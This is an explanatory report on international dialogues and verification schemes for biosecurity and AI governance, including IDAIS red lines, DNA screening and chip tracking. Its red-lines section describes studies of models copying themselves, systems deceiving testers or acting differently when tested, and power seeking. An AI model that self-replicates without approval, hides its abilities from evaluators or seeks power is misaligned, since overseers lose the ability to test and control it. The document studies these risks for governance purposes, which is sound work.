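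The newest channel is about artificial intelligence. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar, California, to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies and government representatives took part, and that the meeting produced seven principles and started a continuing "Asilomar Process". Such groups usually produce principles first, and it is too early to say whether anything firmer will follow.

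### The Tianjin Guidelines

According to Tianjin University, the Chinese government proposed a model code for biologists in 2015, and China and Pakistan developed it in a working paper for the convention's members in 2016. The idea therefore did not come from an unofficial meeting. Experts discussed the code at a workshop in Tianjin in 2018, but the members did not adopt it.

In January 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins centre and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) began revising the Chinese–Pakistani paper so that scientists elsewhere could accept it. The partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes "close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. The partners held two online workshops, and scientists from 21 countries took part in the discussions. They did this while Washington and Beijing were accusing each other over the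 origins of Covid-19.

The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) signed its endorsement on 7 July 2021. The signatories of its *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) include Depei Liu, a Chinese medical scientist, and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. Their signatures show that senior scientists from both countries were willing to endorse the text, but the endorsement was not an independent judgement, because the IAP's coordinator, Peter McGrath, had helped to write the text.

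China's ambassador to the United Nations then sent the Guidelines to the Secretary-General "upon instructions from my Government", and the full text is attached to Zhang (2021), *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The Guidelines' ten headings are ethics, laws, responsible conduct, respect for research participants, the management of research, training, publication, public engagement, the role of institutions, and international cooperation. Under the Guidelines, scientists "should be aware" that others could misuse their work, journals should weigh the benefits of publishing a finding against the risks, and institutions should set up ways to monitor and reduce risks.

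Almost nothing in the Guidelines is specific enough to violate. Nobody can observe whether a scientist is aware of a risk, and two honest editors could judge the same paper differently. The easiest items to check are regular ethics training and oversight procedures, since an auditor could ask a university for attendance lists and committee minutes. But the Guidelines don't provide for an auditor or set a minimum, and the opening paragraph only encourages scientists, institutions and governments to adopt "elements" of them.

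China and Pakistan asked the convention's 2022 review conference to endorse the Guidelines, but it did not. The members could not agree on their customary article-by-article declaration and instead adopted a short document that set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. That group has discussed the Guidelines ever since, and the proposed wording has steadily weakened. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, records that an earlier draft used the word "endorse" and that the latest, as of August 2026, used "acknowledge". Iran preferred "take note", the United States wanted to delete the sentence, and China said that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

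An American university helped write the Guidelines and the State Department followed the drafting, but five years later American diplomats were trying to keep them out of the report. Guthrie does not give their reason. One plausible explanation is that the Guidelines had come to look like a Chinese project. South China Morning Post's *China proposes global code of conduct* attributed them in 2021 to an effort "led by China and Pakistan", and Beijing had presented them in Geneva and New York. Official sponsorship put the text before every government but probably made it harder for Washington to accept.

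No government appears to have bound itself to the Guidelines. The answers to the four questions are almost the reverse of those for the black box of 1962. The idea came from a government, and unofficial experts improved it. The evidence that officials took it up is excellent, because a UN document contains the whole text. Yet even if China gets the wording it wants, the members will only have acknowledged a voluntary code.

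### The case for norms that nobody can inspect

Supporters of the Guidelines do not claim they are enforceable. In *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, the InterAcademy Partnership argues that endorsement would continue work the Convention's members had already begun, since their 2006 review conference recognised codes of conduct as useful. The Guidelines aim for a "culture of responsibility" that would prevent misuse without hindering good research.

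The argument behind this phrase is practical. Colleagues who work nearby are best placed to notice that a project has gone wrong, and a written standard gives a junior researcher something to cite when raising a doubt. SIPRI had the same idea when it wanted laboratory staff to check their managers' answers. A code can also apply to private laboratories that treaty inspectors would have no reason to visit.

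A second argument is based on the limits of inspection. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, notes that some specialists increasingly doubt that true verification is possible, because the same equipment and processes can be used for medicine and weapons. If they are right, waiting for a verifiable agreement means never getting one. Guthrie adds that biological weapons have not spread the way many people feared fifty years ago, and largely credits the convention, even though it has no inspectors.

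That record is evidence that norms have an effect, but armies also had practical reasons to avoid biological weapons. The secret Soviet programme is harder for optimists to explain. A code of conduct works best on people who are careless or undecided and free to speak. It works least well where a state orders the work and punishes those who talk, which is the danger the convention was written to address.

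### Screening synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which will build the molecule and ship it. Before shipping, a company that screens orders compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the material.

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and gene companies formed consortia to use it. The US government issued guidance in 2010, but only as voluntary best practice. The need for something stronger had been clear since 2006, when a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox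 DNA without adequate checks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this sale among the early warnings.

DNA companies that screened their orders bore a cost that their competitors could avoid. To lower that cost, NTI and the World Economic Forum convened a technical consortium from industry, universities, governments and civil society to develop the Common Mechanism, a screening tool that any DNA provider in the world could use, with guidelines for checking customers. In 2024 the work passed to a new organisation in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The consortium was international, but it did not bring together two hostile sides, so it resembled an industrial standards committee more than a Pugwash study group. Its main product was also unusual for a dialogue, because companies can install software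 without waiting for their governments to reach an agreement.

Wheeler (2024) reported in *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening*, an article written with NTI and IBBIS staff, that no country yet required screening by law. Three sets of rules have appeared since the start of 2024, and they differ most in who does the checking.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Who checks |
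|---|---|---|
| ISO 20688-2, an international technical standard (2024) | Producers that choose to follow it | Auditors, if a producer brings them in |
| US framework (April 2024) | Buyers with federal research money | Largely the suppliers themselves, by declaring that they comply |
| US national policy (November 2026) | Buyers with federal life sciences money | The US standards agency, NIST, which tests screening software and suppliers |

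The standard has the widest nominal reach. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that it directs producers to use a sequence-screening mechanism, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no state has to adopt the standard.

The American rules took a detour. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how it works:

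1. Laboratories with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA or RNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers.
2. A certified supplier runs every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through software that NIST has verified. It also verifies customers, reports flagged orders and keeps records for at least eight years.
3. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.
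4. NIST tests suppliers and software by simulating an attacker.
5. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

This is specific, and someone is responsible for finding breaches, so it is the easiest to verify of the biosecurity measures that unofficial experts helped prepare. It does not take full effect until October 2027.

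The policy has large gaps. Privately funded laboratories can buy from any supplier. NTI wants Congress to cover all suppliers, and bills in both chambers would partly do that, as would the mandatory rules that researchers and former White House officials demanded in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Congress has not passed either bill, and a later president could rewrite the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, collects scientists' complaints. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the minimum length lets people avoid screening by splitting up their orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not address benchtop machines already in use, or ways of altering a pathogen without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part. All three still think screening is worthwhile.

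Treaty inspectors usually gain trust by publishing what they find, but an attacker could use a public list of suppliers that failed a test to decide where to buy. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio therefore favour policies that preserve some uncertainty about which companies are lax. By 2030, they aim for more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A government with access to the results could measure progress on both targets, but outsiders would have to trust much of what they were told.

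NTI and IBBIS deserve part of the credit for these rules, though the basic idea came from companies and policy analysts well before the consortium existed. Screening also became national policy without an agreement between rival states. The United States has not promised any other country that it will enforce the policy, and no foreign body can check whether it does. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and Chinese and Western AI scientists also called for screening at an IDAIS meeting in 2026. Hopkins expects the practice to spread more through trade than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers will have to meet American requirements to sell to American customers.

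### The official talks and the American promise

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised almost everyone, because the United States had ended the protocol talks. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel advised diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and worry about the technology later.

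Trump's proposal for AI verification involved little technology to worry about. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it and that the White House published no plan. The American delegation brought no paper on it to the working group in December 2025. On 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. He raised verification in his last paragraph, without mentioning AI.

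Some of these uses are sensible, since software that reads thousands of papers, patents and purchase records might notice a pattern worth asking about. But an unusual pattern rarely shows what a laboratory intends. Someone would still need the right to inspect it, which Washington has not offered. When the working group met again in August 2026, only Iran had submitted a paper by the opening day, and the American delegation was raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

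The working group covers seven subjects, including scientific advice, national laws, aid to poorer members, and compliance and verification. It decides by consensus, so any one country can block the report. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, but this agreement is provisional and lapses if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in earlier sessions, and the United States was now resisting several passages as well. The oldest dispute, over whether exporting countries may refuse to sell biological equipment to other members, remained partly unresolved.

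Even if the negotiations succeeded completely, the convention would still have no inspectors. The draft would create two standing bodies, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation, and a working group to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including binding ones. Delegates settled most of that group's agenda in August by using wording from the treaty's first article.

The last session opens in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and runs for five days. The review conference that would act on the report is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie heard some delegates wonder whether to move the work to the Geneva Protocol, which covers only the use of weapons.

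## What the AI safety dialogues have agreed among themselves, 2019–2026

American and Chinese experts began regular private talks about artificial intelligence because of its military uses. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing opened a track two dialogue on AI and national security. Its leading figures were John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who led the Tsinghua centre.

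Other channels followed. In 2023 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva, in talks that the Financial Times revealed in January 2024. The Asia Society in New York runs a track 1.5 series. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, also brings American and Chinese specialists together. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination that Carnegie held in Shanghai in July 2025. Carnegie held it with two Tsinghua institutes, two Oxford groups and Concordia, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The rules allowed participants to repeat what they had heard but not to say who had said it. Like the Dartmouth meetings, such talks leave little that a historian can compare with later government texts.

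The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closer to Pugwash. Scientists meet for a few days, agree a statement and publish it with their names.

### Who attends IDAIS

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua and a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). CHAI is Russell's research centre and was a partner in the event.

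The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, now organises the series. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Some hosts have their own interests, however. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner in the 2025 meeting, trains models. The Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the 2024 Venice meeting, publishes the magazine Noema. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with Pugwash and calls the Venice statement the most substantive so far.

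The dialogues' links to government are mainly with China. The scientists drafted statements in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, then presented them to senior Chinese officials. According to the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm" in 2024. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, also met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Concordia notes that the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

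The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include an executive of Singapore's technology regulator and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body that collects Chinese companies' safety commitments. Nobody who signed the first four statements listed a post in the American government. So the Chinese government has heard from the dialogue regularly, but the published record shows no comparable contact with the American government.

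### What the five statements asked for

The scientists have changed their minds about the main danger, and about who should do the checking.

| Statement | Main concern | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier models, the most capable general systems of the day | National regulators and independent auditors |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Systems crossing five red lines | National regulators, with an international audit of their rules |
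| Venice, September 2024 | A world unprepared for an AI catastrophe | National authorities, an international body and, in time, states checking one another |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Systems that deceive the people controlling them | An international body for standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons | Testers within each jurisdiction |

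The Oxford signatories asked governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including copies of open-source models, and to monitor large data centres. They wanted red lines that would force the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, along with all its copies, but did not say what the lines should be. Nobody can reliably shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded, which may be why the later statements put more weight on testing before release. The Oxford signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

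The Beijing meeting specified the red lines and added an incentive. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that a country have access to global markets only if an international audit finds that its domestic rules meet a common standard. The audit would examine regulations, though, so a country could pass without enforcing them.

The Venice statement is the most detailed on institutions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes three things:

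1. National safety authorities would agree on emergency measures, including the registration of models, the reporting of incidents, contingency plans and "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger a response.
2. Developers would have to show that powerful models are safe. Each red line would have an early-warning threshold set below it. A model under the threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists, and independent auditors would get access to its staff, systems and records.
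3. Governments and philanthropists would pay for research on verification, so that a state could check a developer's test results without learning its secrets, and eventually check another state's declarations about large training runs.

The last proposal addresses verification, a problem that occupied nuclear negotiators for decades. The signatories made the same comparison, noting that trusted verification had allowed rival states to reach agreements before. They had no method yet and asked for funding to find one.

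The scientists' earlier warnings were about the future, but in Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for safety evaluations before and after release, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines on behaviour that outsiders could verify. Concordia, whose chief executive signed the statement, saw a greater sense of urgency in the shift from future to present risks.

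The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford institute held the London meeting at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. It turned to attacks by people using AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories expected people with very little capacity of their own to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

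The signatories' requests were more practical than before. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and, where needed, a delay in release, and to give vetted defenders early access to new models to repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were asked to try removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. The signatories also wanted screening of synthetic DNA orders to be comprehensive and mandatory, which goes further than the American policy of November 2026.

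Two of the London proposals are relevant to verifiable commitments. The signatories proposed that the thresholds rest on "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They did not say who would be party to the compact, so it could be a treaty, a national law or a contract between a government and a company. The official Chinese version uses *falü qiyue*, which is closer to "legal contract" but does not settle which is meant. The signatories also asked leading jurisdictions, the United States and China in particular, to develop "domestic capacity" to test models. They wanted countries to share information about attacks, but proposed no way for one country to check another.

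That is a retreat from Venice, and the statement gives no reason for it. The subject may explain it, because two governments that both fear terrorists can cooperate without inspecting each other. Neither suspects the other of wanting the attack to succeed. There may also have been too little time, since diplomats could hardly negotiate an inspection system within the year that the scientists thought remained. Domestic testing could also be read as a first step, because a government that cannot evaluate its own companies' models will not be able to evaluate another country's claims about theirs.

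### Could anyone tell if a red line had been crossed?

The Beijing red lines forbid a mix of capabilities, acts and intentions, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Red line | What defines it | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build an equally able one, without explicit human approval and assistance | A capability, with an exception for approval | A model makes a working copy of itself in a sealed test, or a copy turns up running on a computer where nobody authorised it |
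| Power seeking: no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | An act, though "unduly" brings in its purpose | No agreed measurement |
| Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons treaties | An effect on what people can do | People who use the model do much better on relevant tasks than a similar group without it |
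| Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | A capability | A model breaks into a realistic test network without help |
| Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | A capability that affects the tests themselves | No direct measurement, only the rate at which testers catch models that other researchers have trained to deceive |

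For the lines on capability, a positive result is much more informative than a negative one. If a model copies itself in a test, it can do so, but a model that fails might succeed next month with a better prompt or better tools. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, makes a similar point about the companies' own testing, which looks for dangerous abilities but does not establish that a system is safe or reliable.

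Self-replication is the easiest of the five red lines to define, but researchers have still reached different conclusions about it. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials, and concluded that AI had passed the red line. Team member Xudong Pan later signed the Shanghai statement. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose scientists had also signed IDAIS statements, tested 18 leading models against its own set of red lines and reported that none had crossed one. Taken literally, the Beijing wording supports the Fudan team's conclusion, because it forbids systems from being "able" to copy themselves. But it does not specify how much help testers may give or how secure the test computer should be, and a threshold for regulators would have to specify both.

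The other half of that red line is harder to apply. A company can use AI to write most of the code for its next model and still comply, however fast its models improve, as long as an engineer approves and assists. The organisers of a later campaign for red lines evidently found this inadequate. In September 2026 they joined AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

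Power seeking is the vaguest red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article in favour of red lines on the OECD's AI policy site, asks whether a persuasive answer would count, or a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task. It suggests defining power seeking as an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. This definition removes the need to guess at motives, but it is too broad, because an assistant that installs a program at its user's request also gains capability.

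The weapons line depends on the word "substantially", which the Beijing text does not quantify. By the London meeting, the scientists were citing controlled studies in which AI gave substantial help with virology protocols compared with internet access alone. Help with a protocol is much less than help with a whole weapon, so this is not necessarily a breach, but the Beijing text gives a regulator no way to decide. The reference to the treaties adds little, because they bind states and depend on what a state intends to do with a material, and an AI model has no stockpile to declare.

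Cyberattacks raise the most awkward question. The London statement says frontier systems could carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. On a strict reading of the Beijing text, those capabilities are at or very near the line. The London statement does not call this a breach, and it asks for identity checks, monitoring and delayed release rather than a shutdown of the systems.

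The change makes sense because defenders need models that find security holes, and a ban on the capability would take it away from them too. The London approach is closer to the general-purpose criterion in the chemical and biological treaties and has the same drawback, because someone has to judge each user's purpose. The group has not explained how the two approaches fit together.

Deception can make the evidence for the other lines unreliable, because a model that hides its abilities from testers will appear to comply with all of them. Researchers can train a model to conceal something and see whether colleagues detect it, much as SIPRI once considered secretly converting a laboratory to test its inspectors. This only measures how well testers detect deceptions that people have thought of. The Shanghai statement also distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what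 it tends to do. Testing for both is harder still, because a system may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Agreeing on words

Experts in these dialogues also have to check whether they mean the same things by the same words. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". When a Chinese colleague endorses AI *anquan*, an English speaker may think of systems escaping human control while the colleague means data leaks or forbidden content. Chinese companies' voluntary promises appeared in English as "AI Safety Commitments" in 2024 and, more accurately, as "AI Security and Safety Commitments" in 2025.

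"Red line" has the same problem. China requires AI companies to show that their models will not produce banned content on sensitive topics, and the article on the OECD site counts this rule as a kind of prohibition. Western signatories of the IDAIS statements presumably did not have censorship in mind. The meaning of "verification" varies by profession as well as by language. In the contents list of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means assessing whether a system works as specified, while diplomats use it for checks on another government.

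There has been some convergence on setting a warning threshold below each red line. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called these thresholds "yellow lines" in a Shanghai speech in July 2024. The Venice statement adopted the same structure two months later, and two scientists from his laboratory signed it. Anthropic had published a policy with graduated thresholds in 2023, and the Venice signatories said they were building on such policies. In 2025, Zhou's laboratory and Concordia published a risk framework with early-warning indicators and red lines for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception.

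Specialists in both countries can therefore now discuss a model's test results in roughly the same terms. IDAIS is unlikely to have created these terms, since companies and laboratories already had most of them. The meetings probably helped spread them, and gave Chinese researchers a text with well-known names on it to cite at home.

### Scientists' reports with governments behind them

The Singapore Consensus began at a conference that Singapore's government organised in April 2025. Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* aims to identify areas of technical research that people broadly agree are valuable. The areas fall into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. Euronews (2025) mentions research on thresholds that would show when to intervene, and on tests for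 systems that operate outside human control.

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises the Chinese government and has signed three IDAIS statements, told Euronews that rivals might cooperate on this for the same reason that governments do not want nuclear accidents in opposing countries. The analogy works best for safety techniques that do not also make a model more powerful, because a government will hesitate to share anything that helps a competitor catch up. The July 2026 edition covers loss-of-control risk assessment and secure infrastructure for evaluations. It also sorts research priorities by policy area but, like the earlier edition, does not limit what anyone may build.

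The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, came out of the British summit of November 2023. It summarises the evidence on what general AI systems can do, the risks, and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. According to the press release for the second edition (2026), more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel. The British government provides the secretariat.

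These documents fall between track one and track two. The scientists write as individuals and cannot commit anyone, but governments commission the work, pay for the staff and choose some of the reviewers, which gives the texts a standing that an IDAIS statement lacks. A minister can cite the Report knowing that a nominee from the same government may have commented on it. The texts are also cautious, because one that has to satisfy so many nominees will not include a demand that a particular country accept inspectors.

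China's own hybrid is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of research institutions that acts as the counterpart of other countries' official AI safety institutes. In July 2025 an official of the state planning agency confirmed that the member institutions had set it up with government support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that the government's priority at home remained economic growth through AI. If so, Chinese experts may be free to sign strong statements abroad partly because the statements place no burden on their government.

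The overlap in people will make influence hard to trace. The three founders of IDAIS other than Bengio are senior advisers to the Report, and Xue and Yao have appeared at the Chinese association's events. An idea that a government adopts could have come through any of these routes.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched a public campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, with help from Russell's centre at Berkeley. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The call launched with more than 200 prominent signatories and later passed 300, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, which inspects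 chemical plants.

The campaign is an appeal to governments, not a dialogue, and it leaves open where the lines should be. Its organisers give examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and banning systems that nobody can switch off, but do not endorse any. They argue that a future treaty would need a clear list of prohibitions, auditable methods of verification and an independent body to oversee it. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits that description. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, but it is a weaker precedent because the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it.

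The organisers planned for countries to endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and for a UN dialogue in Geneva to define them further in July. By December, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution or willing states would open treaty negotiations. The organisers' own account of progress to mid-2026 lists contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, but no government that had accepted the request.

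They are encouraged that, by their account, the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. But they ran the workshops themselves, and people who attend a meeting on red lines are likely to know the usual list. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on one of the workshops, has seven areas. It adds human rights and AI control of critical infrastructure, and groups children's safety with manipulation. It also states that the specific red lines it lists do not represent full consensus among participants.

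Governments' priorities at the UN dialogue were far from the campaign's. Organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group whose submissions ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

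Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for internationally agreed red lines on AI in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November the UN Secretary-General asked countries to set up AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call wanted by the end of the month.

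### The critics and the organisers

The people who sign these statements chose to take part. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long argued that fears of AI taking over are exaggerated, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. Agreement among worried scientists from rival countries still shows that the worry is not just one side's tactic, but it is poor evidence of what the whole profession thinks. Saunders's Tajik dialogue had the same weakness.

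Journalists and sympathisers have both complained about vagueness. Futurism wrote that the Venice statement emphasised remedies but was "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might arise. The organisers reply that definitions will come later. The Beijing group called its list of red lines non-exhaustive and asked researchers to turn them into tests before any system came close to crossing them. The Global Call's organisers leave the wording to what they call "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Deferring definitions is a sensible way to gather signatures, but it postpones the kind of detail over which the talks on a complete test ban broke down.

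The people who build the most powerful systems are mostly missing from IDAIS. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and senior figures from the Chinese companies Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun have signed at least once. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek signed any of the first four statements. These developers are better represented in the Global Call, which was signed by Anthropic's head of information security, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed as a company. The three American companies did not, and their employees' signatures do not bind them.

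A deeper objection is that developers could not comply even if everyone agreed on the lines. The article on the OECD site concedes that companies "probably" cannot prove that current models will stay within a red line, because nobody understands the models well enough and users keep finding ways round the safeguards. It argues that regulators should set the requirement anyway, as they do for nuclear reactors, and let developers work out how to meet it. For today's most capable systems, that would amount to a ban until the science improves. Few governments seem ready for one, and the London signatories asked for less.

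In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying led, Dong proposes starting with verification. Dong argues that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere should decide together which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before release, and how outsiders can confirm it without seeing a company's trade secrets. Dong adds that it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics, since people will still argue about where to put the red lines and who supplied the test data.

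## Technical proposals for checking AI agreements, 2023–2026

Seismometers suited a test ban because they could record a bomb's tremor but nothing about its design. Researchers who want checkable AI agreements are looking for an instrument with the same property. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, an ideal scheme would show one party that the other was following the rules while both kept their most important secrets.

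Most proposals focus on chips, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips over several months, and few companies can make them. A trained model, by contrast, is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone can copy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the basic scheme. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep records that accounted for the snapshots, and governments would track chips so that nobody could collect a large secret stock.

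Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most techniques needed years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without these techniques. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics in *Verification for International AI Governance* and still found workable approaches, although they expected severe political resistance to detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

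*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two tasks, which are confirming that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is and confirming that no large-scale computing goes undeclared. It describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence are close to ready, but security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters are not.

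### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on its chips with an inventory. This needs no new technology, but a determined cheat can defeat it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers sent servers to China and left non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in their place, and that one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Inspectors would therefore have to read the labels and also check that the machines work.

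An inspector could also avoid travelling by naming a chip by its serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby embassy. A chip that had already left the country would be hard to deliver in time. The owner might send a replica or a different chip with a forged number, so embassy staff would need training. No export authority uses this method yet.

Chips could also report their own location. Each advanced chip holds a secret key that it can use to sign a reply to a message from a server at a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would rule out Beijing as the chip's location. Delaying the reply only makes a chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, a cheat would have to extract the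 key, take over the server or use a faster connection than the verifier had allowed for.

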